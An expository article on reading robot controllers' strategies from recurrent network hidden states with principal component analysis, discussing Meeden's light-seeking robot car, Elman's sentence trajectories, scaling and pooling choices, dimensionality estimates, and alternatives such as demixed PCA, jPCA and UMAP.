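# Reading a robot controller's strategy from its hidden states with principal component analysis

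## Robot controllers and their hidden states

A robot's controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into commands for its motors. In much robotics research, the controller is a neural network, a set of simple numerical units joined by connections whose weights come from training or simulated evolution rather than an engineer's design. Such a network may drive, walk or reach well even though nobody can yet describe how. To find out, researchers record the activity of the network's internal units while the robot moves. Even five units are too many to plot on ordinary axes, so researchers use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions along which the recorded values vary most, to draw the activity as a path in two or three dimensions. They then compare the path with what the robot was doing.

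In *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, Meeden (1996) described a method in which the designer chooses the sensors, the units and the task, adapts the network, and only then analyzes it to explain its control principles. Her robot, carbot, was a modified toy car about 23 cm long that drove in a box of 1.2 by 0.6 metres with a light in one corner. It had to keep moving, stay off the walls, and alternately approach and avoid the light.

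### Controllers with and without memory

The simplest controller is a fixed function from the current readings to the current commands. A feedforward network computes such a function by passing activity from input units to hidden units, which have no direct connection to the sensors or motors, and then to output units. Carbot's network had seven inputs (four touch sensors, two light sensors and a unit that signalled whether to seek or avoid the light) and four outputs, which set the direction and the on/off state of the drive motor and the steering motor. If a network like this is purely feedforward, the same seven input values always produce the same output activations.

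Some tasks require a network to remember earlier inputs. Suppose a network receives one number at a time and must produce the next. In the series 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5, one of Meeden's examples, each number determines the next, so a feedforward network can learn it. In 1 2 3 4 5 1 3 5 2 4, a 2 leads to 3 if it follows a 1 and to 4 if it follows a 5, so the network needs the previous number as well as the current one. The series 1 2 3 1 2 4 1 2 5 5 is harder still, because the pair 1 2 can lead to 3, 4 or 5, depending on the number before the pair. Similarly, when a robot car's bumpers register nothing, whether it should keep backing away from a wall may depend on what happened a second ago.

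A recurrent network feeds its internal activity back into itself. Meeden used the simple recurrent network, a design that Elman (1990) set out in *Finding Structure in Time*: a group of context units stores an exact copy of the hidden units' last values and delivers it to the hidden units along with the next input. With time running in steps, the network computes

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

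$$a_t = g(V h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of $m$ sensor readings at step $t$, $a_t$ is the list of $k$ motor commands, and $h_t$, the hidden state, is the list of activations of the $n$ hidden units. $W$ is an $n \times n$ table of weights; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly unit $j$'s previous value affects unit $i$. $U$, of size $n \times m$, weights the effects of the sensor readings on the hidden units, and $V$, of size $k \times n$, weights the hidden units' effects on the motor commands. The bias $b$ adds one constant per hidden unit. The function $f$ maps each hidden unit's sum into a fixed range, which is 0 to 1 for the logistic function and −1 to 1 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The function $g$ converts the weighted sums of hidden activations into commands the motors can execute. If every entry of $W$ is zero, earlier hidden states have no effect and the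 network is feedforward.

These tables can be small. Carbot's network had five hidden units, so $W$ held 25 weights, $U$ 35 and $V$ 20. Meeden gave the output units biases too, which made nine biases and 89 numbers in total.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's design on strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar. When they grouped the hidden states by similarity, they found that the states held information about the entire route through the grammar so far, to the extent that the route helped predict the next symbol.

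At each step, a gated network computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it multiplies into its state to set how much of the old content stays. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps a single vector $h_t$, which moves part of the way from its old value towards a candidate value, as *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) describes. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside $h_t$. In both designs, $h_t$ is the hidden state and feeds the output. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) also counts $c_t$ as part of the LSTM's state, so a recording of $h_t$ alone omits some of what the LSTM carries forward.

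### State space and trajectory

Each hidden state is a point in the state space, which has $n$ axes, one for each hidden unit. As the robot acts, the point moves, and the sequence of points is called the trajectory.

Two units are enough to see how this works. Take a robot with one touch sensor, where $x_t$ is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, and let its hidden units follow

$$h_{1,t} = \tanh(2h_{1,t-1} + 4x_t), \qquad h_{2,t} = \tanh(2x_t)$$

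Unit 2 has no connection to the past. Unit 1 receives its own last value with a weight of 2. Pasemann (2017), in *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop*, shows that a tanh unit with a self-connection above 1 can have two stable values for the same input, and so can serve as a short-term memory. With a self-connection of 2 and no contact, those values are about −0.96 and +0.96. Start unit 1 at the lower one and let the robot touch a wall once, at step 2:

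| Step | Touch sensor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

With unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical, the trajectory starts at the left edge of a square, jumps to the upper right corner, drops to the middle of the right edge and stays there. The sensor reads 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but the two points lie on opposite sides of the square because the hidden state retains a record of the contact.

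Training can produce a similar arrangement. Elman's smallest network, with one input unit and two hidden units, was trained to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000 bits. Every third bit was 0 if the two before it matched and 1 if they differed. After training, one hidden unit became highly active when the inputs repeated and the other when they alternated. A 1 that follows a 1 therefore corresponds to a different point in the plane of the two units than a 1 that follows a 0, and the network's predictions differ too.

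In the strict mathematical sense, a trajectory is the path of a system that runs under one unchanging rule. A working controller doesn't fit this definition, because each new sensor reading changes the rule that takes $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$. Pasemann argues that when the readings change almost as fast as the hidden state, the recorded path is not a trajectory of any single dynamical system, and he calls it a "meta-transient". The word is also used more loosely for any succession of hidden states during a run, which is harmless as long as nobody assumes that the path would look the same if the readings were constant. The distinction also matters for fixed points, the states at which a network remains under a constant input.

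### The closed loop

The readings themselves depend on what the robot has just done. A command turns the wheels, the body moves, the light sensors point somewhere else, and the next input differs. Write $s_t$ for the condition of the body and its surroundings at step $t$: position, heading, the places of walls and lights. Then

$$s_{t+1} = B(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = S(s_{t+1})$$

where $B$ stands for the physics and $S$ for the sensors. Together with the two network equations these close the loop. Surroundings can also change on their own, as when somebody moves the light, and from the readings alone a controller may have no means of separating such a change from the effect of its own motion. Nobody can compute the trajectory from $W$, $U$, $V$ and $b$ alone, because the inputs are missing until the body has moved.

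*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that slides left and right while objects fall towards it, sensing them with seven distance-measuring rays. Simulated evolution shaped its network of 14 neurons to catch circles and avoid diamonds, and the best agent reached a mean score of 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It first centres the object, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. Beer thinks the sweeps probably accentuate differences that the seven rays would otherwise hardly register, so the agent's movements help produce the readings that guide its later movements.

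Beer also held objects at fixed distances instead of letting them fall. At the closest distance, the agent reversed its usual behaviour, centring the diamond and moving away from the circle. This never happens in a normal run, because by the time an object is that close, the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond. Anyone who studied the network only with objects fixed at that distance would mistake the reversal for its normal behaviour.

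The full system has 16 equations, 14 for the neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent. Beer found that plotting both position coordinates with the output of a single neuron gave the clearest pictures of the system. In his view, the behaviour arises from the interaction of nervous system, body and environment, and can't properly be attributed to any one of them. A trajectory of hidden states likewise results from the network, the body and the surroundings together, even though all its coordinates come from inside the network.

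### What an observer can miss

A behavioural strategy is a repeatable pattern of actions that a robot uses to achieve a goal, together with the conditions for switching between those actions. For example, Beer's agent centres an object, scans it, and then catches or avoids it. Several of Meeden's cars used what she called a two-point turn, whether their goal was to seek the light or to avoid it. They made a short run forward to the right, a longer run backward to the left, and another short run forward to the right.

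Film easily captures the actions in such a pattern, but not the conditions for switching between them. In the two-point turn, a wall usually triggered the change of direction because the box was so small, but the car sometimes changed direction without a wall triggering it. An observer who had seen only the usual cases could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the car turned only when it hit a wall.

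Two controllers could each drive carbot up to the light and then turn away for different reasons. The bumper controller turns because a front touch sensor has hit the wall, and the goal controller turns because a hidden unit that stayed high throughout the approach has dropped, marking the end of the search. The light stands in a corner, so the car reaches the light and the wall at nearly the same moment, and the two runs could look identical on film.

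The goal controller is plausible. In one set of experiments, Meeden held the goal input at zero, so no outside signal told the network whether to seek or avoid the light. She trained ten networks with a form of back-propagation (a method that adjusts weights to reduce the error in the output), and three developed a hidden unit with a goal-like role. In the example she plotted, the unit stayed at its maximum most of the time and fell sharply for a few steps just as the car reached the light. It also fell several times when it should not have. Still, these three networks took an average of 20.21 steps to reach a goal, compared with 29.84 for the other seven.

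More observation can sometimes distinguish the two controllers. If the experimenter moves the wall back, the bumper controller drives on past the light, while the goal controller turns where it did before. But the experimenter has to think of that test, and would get the idea from a recording of the hidden unit.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and infer an internal memory where there is none. In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) gave a simulated agent a purely reactive controller, and it completed tasks that seem, from outside, to require internal states. Its recent history of interaction with its surroundings was an important part of the explanation, since an agent's position and orientation can partly take the place of memory.

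Scores are no better a guide. Meeden, McGraw and Blank (1993), in *Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle*, compared recurrent and feedforward controllers on the simpler task of moving without hitting walls. The training procedure punished the recurrent networks on 27.31% of steps and the feedforward networks on 29.53%, a small but statistically significant difference. Some of the feedforward networks received their own last motor settings as input, which gave them one step of memory.

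Hidden states can differ even when the robot's movements are the same. A network usually has more hidden units than motor commands, so many hidden states produce the same command. Adding any change $d$ for which $Vd = 0$ to $h_t$ leaves the motor commands unchanged. Pasemann describes a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles with eight hidden neurons, only two of which connect to the motors. Two of the others fluctuate irregularly while the robot turns. After a complete right turn they settle into a cycle of two states, and after a complete left turn into a cycle of four. The network thus retains a trace of which way the robot turned, with no effect on its current movement. Pasemann suggests that such a trace could serve as a memory for later decisions, but there is not yet evidence that the robot uses it.

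A recorded path through hidden states generally mixes traces of this kind with values that only reflect the sensor readings, like unit 2 in the example above, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the raw numbers alone. What can they learn from such a path about how a robot achieves its task, beyond what its movements already show?

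## Projecting hidden states onto principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) provides new axes for plotting the path of a network's state through the space of its $n$ hidden units. Each axis is a weighted combination of the units, with weights computed from the recorded states. Plotting two of the units directly is easier, but it may miss important variation that is spread across many units and appears only faintly in any one of them.

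### The procedure

The robot runs, and at each of $T$ time steps the researcher saves the hidden state $h_t$. The researcher then works out the average state and subtracts it from every recorded one:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \tilde h_t = h_t - \bar h$$

Subtracting the mean hidden state moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. Without this step, the first axis may mostly reflect where the cloud lies instead of how it spreads.

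The centred states go into the covariance matrix, an $n \times n$ table:

$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde h_t \tilde h_t^{\top}$$

The $i$th entry on the diagonal is the variance of unit $i$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance of units $i$ and $j$, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

Now take any direction in state space, written as a list $v$ of $n$ weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of the recorded states along that direction is $v^{\top} C v$. The directions that PCA uses are the eigenvectors of $C$, which the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning:

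$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $v_k^{\top}$ gives the variance along $v_k$ on the left and $\lambda_k$ on the right, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, and no other direction has a larger variance. The second component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on through all $n$.

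The last step is to project. The score of state $h_t$ on component $k$ is

$$z_{k,t} = v_k^{\top}(h_t - \bar h)$$

Plotting the first score against the second and joining the points in time order gives the trajectory. Its orientation is partly arbitrary. If $v_k$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v_k$, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same path. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different recording can swap or rotate the corresponding components.

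Two formulas summarize the eigenvalues. The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total:

$$\text{explained variance}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the recording occupies:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the ratio a softer count of the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue slightly above zero adds one to a strict count of nonzero eigenvalues but barely changes the ratio.

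PCA is also a method of compression. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) write it as the search for a matrix $D$ that minimizes

$$\lVert X - D^{\top} D X \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the centred states, one per column, and $D$ holds the retained components, one per row. $DX$ gives the scores, and $D^{\top}$ turns the scores back into approximate hidden states. Nothing about goals, sensor readings or actions enters this formula. Any match between a component and something the robot does is a finding, since the method did not aim for it.

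The squared distance between two hidden states is the sum, over all $n$ components, of the squared differences between their scores. A two-dimensional PCA plot includes only two of those terms, so two states are at least as far apart in state space as they are on the plot, and states that coincide on the plot may still be far apart along the other components.

### An example with three units

Suppose that a recording of three hidden units gives the covariance matrix

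$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.025 \end{pmatrix}$$

Units 1 and 2 vary a lot and mostly together, with a correlation of 0.9. Unit 3 varies little and has no correlation with either. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

| Component | Weights on units 1, 2, 3 | Eigenvalue | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0.95 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
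| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.025 | 2.4% |

The first component captures units 1 and 2 rising and falling together, the second is the difference between them, and the third is unit 3 alone. A state whose three units differ from their averages by 0.8, 0.6 and −0.1 has scores of about 0.99, 0.14 and −0.1 on these components. The participation ratio is $1.025^2 / 0.905625$, or 1.16, so by this measure the activity is close to one-dimensional. A plot of the first two components shows 97.6% of the variance, and most readers would take it as nearly complete.

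But suppose the motor command depends only on unit 3, with a weight of 5, so that $V = (0 \;\; 0 \;\; 5)$. The variance of the command is then $5^2 \times 0.025 = 0.625$, which is larger than the variance of unit 1. The plot omits unit 3, so two states at the same point on it could turn the wheels in opposite directions.

A researcher who has the weights can check for this by computing $V v_k$, the change in the motor command per unit of movement along component $k$, before the output function $g$ acts. Here it is 0 for the first two components and 5 for the third. The example is artificial, but researchers have also found trained networks in which low-variance activity drives the output.

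### Elman's paths through sentences

Plotting hidden-state paths on principal components dates back to at least 1991, when Elman used it on a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units. He had trained the network to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 vocabulary items. Many sentences contained relative clauses, so the network might have to predict a verb that agreed with a noun several words back.

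Grouping states by similarity shows which ones are alike but little about how the network moves from one to the next. Elman went further because he thought that much of the network's knowledge of grammar lay in those movements. He also saw no reason to expect the important directions in the state space to line up with single units.

He froze the weights, passed the training sentences through the network, saved the hidden state after each word, and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Then he projected the hidden states from a few sentences onto them, including the pair "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". On the second component, the two sentences' paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which the words the grammar allowed no longer depended on whether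 the subject was singular or plural.

Component 4 separated nouns from verbs. The plane of components 1 and 3 separated verbs that require an object, verbs that allow one and verbs that exclude one. In the plane of components 1 and 11, the path of the hidden states through a relative clause had roughly the same shape as the path through the main clause but was shifted to one side, and a second relative clause inside the first was shifted again. This pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

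Elman found the components that show the displaced clauses by examining the paths along various dimensions. The first two components alone would not have shown them. Searching this way can turn up false patterns, because 70 components make 2,415 possible pairs and some of them will look meaningful by chance. Elman's pattern is less likely to be chance because he reports that it held for all sentences with the same grammatical form, including sentences that were not in the training data.

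The successive relative clauses also occupied different regions, although the prediction task did not require the network to tell them apart, so separation on a plot is weak evidence that the network uses the difference. Elman cautioned that the plots may give an incomplete picture of the computation, because PCA is linear and the next layer of a network may combine the components in nonlinear ways.

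### Which activity to record

PCA can give different results for different layers of a controller. Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, trained a feedforward network to reproduce 46 reaches filmed from one mouse, using a simulated mouse forelimb with nine muscles. An encoder compresses the target movement into a bottleneck layer, and a decoder with three hidden layers of 512 units turns the bottleneck's activity into muscle commands. The researchers ran PCA on each layer separately.

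The first three components accounted for 98% of the variance in the bottleneck, about 62% in the first decoder layer, 55% in the second and 78.1% in the last. Leonardis and colleagues interpret this as an expansion that mixes features of the task, followed by a return to a few dimensions that fit coordinated patterns of muscle activity. The percentages are consistent with that interpretation, but they depend partly on how many units a layer has. Three components would account for 100% of the variance in any layer of three units.

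Even within one layer, a researcher can record either each unit's summed input or its output after applying the function $f$. If the input to a tanh unit varies between 2 and 4, its output varies only between about 0.96 and 1.00, so the unit contributes substantially to the variance of the inputs but almost nothing to that of the outputs. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) computes the participation ratio for both, and *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that, for networks with random weights, the two values differ unless the network is linear. A similar choice arises in an LSTM, which has a cell state $c_t$ as well as $h_t$. Values in $c_t$ can grow beyond the −1 to 1 range of $h_t$, so the cell state may dominate the leading components if a researcher joins the two vectors.

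### Scaling

Before forming the covariance matrix, a researcher may divide each unit's values by their standard deviation, which gives every unit a variance of 1. In the three-unit example, this changes the order of the components. The matrix now has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 between units 1 and 2, and its eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. Unit 3 becomes the second component, so a two-dimensional plot shows the activity that sets the action.

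Recordings from brains often receive a compromise treatment, soft normalization, which divides each neuron's firing rate by its range plus a constant. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, an analysis of recordings from people with paralysis, uses a constant of 10 Hz. Quiet neurons gain weight under this treatment, but less than they would under full scaling. For a version of the same idea in the three-unit example, add 0.2 to each standard deviation and divide by the result:

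| Treatment | Eigenvalues | Rank of unit 3 | Share of unit 3 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.05, 0.025 | Third | 2.4% | 1.16 |
| Divide by standard deviation plus 0.2 | 1.15, 0.19, 0.06 | Second | 13.8% | 1.45 |
| Divide by standard deviation | 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 | Second | 33.3% | 1.95 |

The network and its behaviour are the same in every row. The measured dimension rises from about one to about two only because the researcher treats the numbers differently.

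Neither leaving hidden units unscaled nor scaling each to unit variance is right in general. Measurements in metres and kilograms need some scaling, because otherwise the choice of units would determine the components. Hidden units in a tanh network already share one range, so their unscaled variances are comparable, which is a fair reason to leave them alone. But a unit with a small variance can have a large effect if its outgoing weights are large. Full scaling helps avoid missing such a unit, but it also makes a unit that barely varies count as much as one that swings across its whole range. Running the analysis both ways takes little extra computation, and a pattern that appears in only one version needs an explanation.

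### Pooling runs and goals

If a researcher applies PCA to each run separately, every run gets its own axes, so the plots can't be overlaid. Pooling the runs before the analysis solves this. Leonardis and colleagues, for example, stacked the time steps of all their clips into one table before applying PCA, so that every reach had the same axes, and then split the scores back into clips to plot them.

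Pooling also adds differences between goals to the variance. Suppose the robot with the three-unit network pursues two goals equally often. The covariance matrix within each goal is the same as before, but unit 3 averages 0.5 above its overall mean during one goal and 0.5 below it during the other. The pooled variance of unit 3 is then $0.025 + 0.5^2 = 0.275$, and unit 3 rises to second place with 21.6% of the variance. A plot of the pooled states shows two separate clouds, one for each goal. If the researcher analysed either goal alone, unit 3 would fall back to third place and out of the plot.

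The result also depends on which average the researcher subtracts. Subtracting each goal's own average removes the gap between the two clouds. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* instead subtracts, at each moment, the average over all the spoken words. This removes the brain activity common to every word and leaves only the differences between words. Doing the same across a robot's goals would remove any sequence of hidden states common to all of them, which might be the routine the researcher hoped to find.

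### Length of recording

A recording needs enough time steps because PCA can find at most $T-1$ components with nonzero variance from $T$ states. For example, 20 steps from a network of 70 units can reveal at most 19 dimensions. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses more time steps than units and discards the first part of each run, when the network is still settling. In a robot, the settling period may be part of the behaviour, such as an initial turn towards the light, so discarding it can remove relevant data.

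Longer recordings raise a different issue because they can contain several patterns of movement. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) hung a simulated humanoid robot with 17 joints from a bungee-like spring for 40 minutes. The robot had no task. Its controller continually adjusted its own weights to keep the sensor readings both varied and predictable, and one pattern of movement gave way to another.

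Martius and colleagues first tried to estimate the dimension of the whole series with standard methods, without much success, because simple movements kept emerging and disappearing in rapid succession. They then cut the record into chunks of equal length, ran PCA on each chunk, and counted the components needed to reach 95% of its variance. The count increased with chunk length. A short chunk tends to contain one movement that takes few dimensions, while a long one mixes several movements, each with its own directions. When they compared 10-second chunks, those close in time overlapped strongly, and some behaviours came back later.

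The study analysed behaviour data (17 measured joint angles) rather than hidden states, but its reasoning also applies to hidden states because it depends only on mixing behaviours in one recording. If a controller's hidden states stay near one plane while the robot drives forward and near another while it reverses, describing a recording of both will take more dimensions than describing either alone. Any statement that a controller's activity is "three-dimensional" therefore needs to specify the time span and behaviours it covers.

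### How many components to keep

Some researchers keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 95%. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* calls such a threshold arbitrary and offers the participation ratio instead. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of leading components given by the ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance. That range is a rule of thumb; in the three-unit example, where the ratio is 1.16, one component explains 92.7%.

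Small samples distort the ratio. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the value computed from $P$ sampled states and $Q$ sampled units when the true value is $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{PR}\right] \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The law assumes that all three numbers are large and that the sampling is random. A researcher who records every unit of a controller can drop the term $1/Q$, which accounts for neurons that a brain experiment would miss. Even then, a true value of 20 is estimated as about 17 from 100 independent states and about 10 from 20 states. Successive hidden states of a moving robot are usually similar, so a run of 1,000 steps may be equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent samples. Chun and colleagues also provide a corrected estimator, including a version for when only the states are sampled.

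Curvature causes the opposite error. A state that moves steadily around a circle can be described by one number, its angle, but it varies equally along two axes, so its participation ratio is 2. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that the ratio may greatly overestimate the dimension of strongly curved activity. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) adds that the ratio describes the spread of the eigenvalues, not the full geometry of the activity or the dimension of an attractor (the set of states on which a system settles).

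A researcher can't tell from these numbers which components matter for the task. Elman would have missed component 11 if he had examined only the first few.

### Other projections

Several other methods also turn high-dimensional recordings into flat pictures. They optimize different quantities, so the distances in their plots mean different things.

Demixed PCA is for recordings in which the researcher already knows the relevant conditions, such as the robot's goal. Kobak and colleagues developed it because ordinary components tend to mix several influences. In recordings from 832 neurons of monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip, the first six principal components held 69% of the variance, but each could reflect the stimulus, the decision and the passage of time together. Their method minimizes

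$$\lVert X_s - F D X \rVert^2$$

where $X_s$ is the data with every state replaced by the average for its condition. One matrix, $D$, compresses the states and a separate one, $F$, reconstructs the averages. This freedom allows the method to separate the conditions while roughly preserving how far apart their averages lie. To handle several task variables, Kobak and colleagues split the data into parts, one for each variable and for their interactions, and find axes for each part.

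Along one demixed axis, a large gap between two goals means that their average states differ a lot relative to other pairs of goals. But axes for different variables need not be at right angles, so the straight-line distance on a plot of "goal" against "decision" is not a distance in state space. The method can separate only labeled variables. It can also fit noise, so Kobak and colleagues add a penalty and test the result on held-out data.

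jPCA looks for rotation. The analyst first reduces the recording with ordinary PCA, commonly to six components, and then fits the equation

$$\dot x = M x, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

Here $x$ is the list of scores and $\dot x$ is its rate of change. The best $M$ minimizes the squared error in $\dot x$. A skew-symmetric matrix equals minus its own transpose and always moves $x$ at right angles to $x$, so the fitted system can rotate $x$ but can't change its length. The eigenvectors of $M$ come in pairs, and each pair defines a plane of rotation.

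Because these planes lie inside the space of ordinary components, a distance on a jPCA plot has the same meaning as on a PCA plot, apart from any earlier scaling. However, the analyst picked the plane because the paths turn in it, and it may hold only a small part of the variance. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, which applies jPCA to a network that moves a simulated arm, notes that the constraint allows only rotations to be fitted. A fitted rotation therefore proves little until the analyst shows that it accounts for much of $\dot x$. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* fits an unconstrained $M$ alongside the skew-symmetric one for comparison, and restricts the input to six components to avoid spurious rotations. The fitted equation is also linear, so it only approximates a recurrent network,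 as *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* points out.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) give up straight axes altogether. t-SNE converts the distances between recorded states into a probability for each pair, high for close neighbours, and arranges points on the page so that the probabilities computed there match as well as possible. UMAP, which *UMAP* (2018) introduced, uses a related approach. For a state $x_i$ and one of its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_j$, it computes a similarity

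$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j) - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each point. It combines $v_{j|i}$ and $v_{i|j}$ into one value $v_{ij}$ for the pair. Then it moves the points on the page until their similarities there, $w_{ij}$, come as close as possible to the $v_{ij}$. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) writes out the cost that it minimizes:

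$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}} \right]$$

The first term pulls similar points together, and the second pushes dissimilar points apart.

These formulas show why distances on a UMAP plot are hard to interpret. The nearest neighbour of any state gets a similarity of exactly 1, whether it lies 0.01 away or 1 away, so a tight group of hidden states and a loose one can look equally compact. If neither of two states is among the other's nearest neighbours, $v_{ij}$ is zero and only the push remains. The cost then contains no target distance for the pair, so the gap between two groups on the plot does not measure how far apart they are in state space. The gap also depends on settings such as the number of neighbours and the minimum spacing of points.

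UMAP and t-SNE can still help identify which states are neighbours and suggest clusters to check by other means. They are less suited to following a robot's path. A long jump on the plot may be a small step in state space, and the plot has no fixed directions $v_k$ that the researcher could multiply by $V$ to find out which movements on it would change the motor command.

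## A worked case: the light-seeking robot car of 1993 and 1994

Two years after Elman plotted the path of a network's hidden state as it processed sentences, Meeden and colleagues did the same for a network that drove a robot car called carbot. They drew carbot's path through its box beside the path of the hidden state on two principal components, with the same step numbers on both. Meeden's doctoral thesis a year later grouped hidden states by distance, transferred them to new networks and altered them there.

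### Training the controllers

In the 1993 task, "light as food", the goal unit switched from seeking light to avoiding it once the light readings reached a set maximum, and switched back once they fell to a set minimum.

The controller was larger than the five-unit network that Meeden used later. It had 20 hidden units and 20 context units, and it received its own last four motor settings in addition to the smaller network's seven inputs. Besides producing motor commands, it was trained to predict its next sensor readings and to copy its current inputs to extra output units (auto-association). On the easier task of moving without hitting walls, networks trained to predict were punished on 13.75% of steps, compared with 21.88% for the others. Auto-association brought no clear benefit, but the light-as-food networks were trained on both prediction and auto-association.

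At every step the car received either a reward or a punishment. It was punished if it touched a wall or stood still. To be rewarded, it also had to increase the sum of its two light readings from one step to the next when seeking light, or decrease the sum when avoiding light.

A reward shows that an action was acceptable, but back-propagation needs a target value for each output. The team got its targets from complementary reinforcement back-propagation, an algorithm that Ackley and Littman had designed for static problems. It treats the activation $p_i$ of motor output $i$ as a probability, and draws a bit $o_i$ that is 1 with that probability. The car carries out the bits, and the error for each output is then

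$$e_i = o_i - p_i \;\; \text{after reward}, \qquad e_i = (1 - o_i) - p_i \;\; \text{after punishment}$$

Suppose an output of 0.7 produces a 1. Reward then gives an error of 0.3, which pushes the output towards 1, while punishment gives an error of −0.7, which pushes it towards 0. The learning rate was 0.3 for reward and 0.1 for punishment, because punishment doesn't show which other action would have been better. Punishment pushes the network towards the opposite action, which is sometimes a bad choice. For example, one of the four bits switched the drive motor on, so punishing a moving car taught it to stop, which was also punished. Meeden reported in 1996 that her networks soon overcame this by developing a large positive bias on that output.

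Most of the training took place in a simulator. The real car needed about two and a half hours for 5,000 steps, so 200,000 steps would have taken about 100 hours per network. The simulator added small random errors to the car's position, heading and light readings at every step. When the team moved trained networks between the simulator and the car, the same network always received less punishment on the car, probably because the real car's movements were less noisy.

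Twenty networks started from different random weights. Without learning, such networks received punishment on 90.42% of steps. The average fell to 50.71% after 100,000 steps of training and 23.37% after 200,000, when the best network reached 17.78%. The paper breaks down the remaining punishments for only one network, and 55% of them came from touching walls. The touch sensors gave no warning of a wall, so perhaps this error could be expected to last longest.

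### Sixteen steps on components 2 and 3

Meeden and colleagues found the same basic strategies in all 20 networks. To avoid the light, the car moved away from it and then turned to face away. To seek the light, the car turned towards it and then approached. If the car met a wall, it backed off and then resumed its approach.

For one trained network, they ran principal component analysis on the hidden activations from 5,000 steps. They then plotted 16 consecutive steps of a simulated run, with component 2 on the horizontal axis and component 3 on the vertical. They shaded the four areas that the hidden state visited most, labeled A to D.

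| Steps | Goal | Car's movement | Hidden state on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Avoid | Backs away from the light | Distinct from the turning phase |
| 4–8 | Avoid | Alternates forward and backward turns until it faces away | Alternates between C and D |
| 9–13 | Seek | Alternates backward and forward turns until it faces the light | Alternates between A and B |
| 14–16 | Seek | Drives forward to the light | Distinct from the turning phase |

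The car reached its two goals at steps 8 and 16, so the hidden state's path divides where the behaviour does, first by goal and then by phase within each goal. Regions A and B are more compact than C and D. Meeden and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which only a few positions in the box give the maximum light reading and many give the minimum, so seeking leaves less room for variation. That is plausible, although the comparison covers only two of the 20 components.

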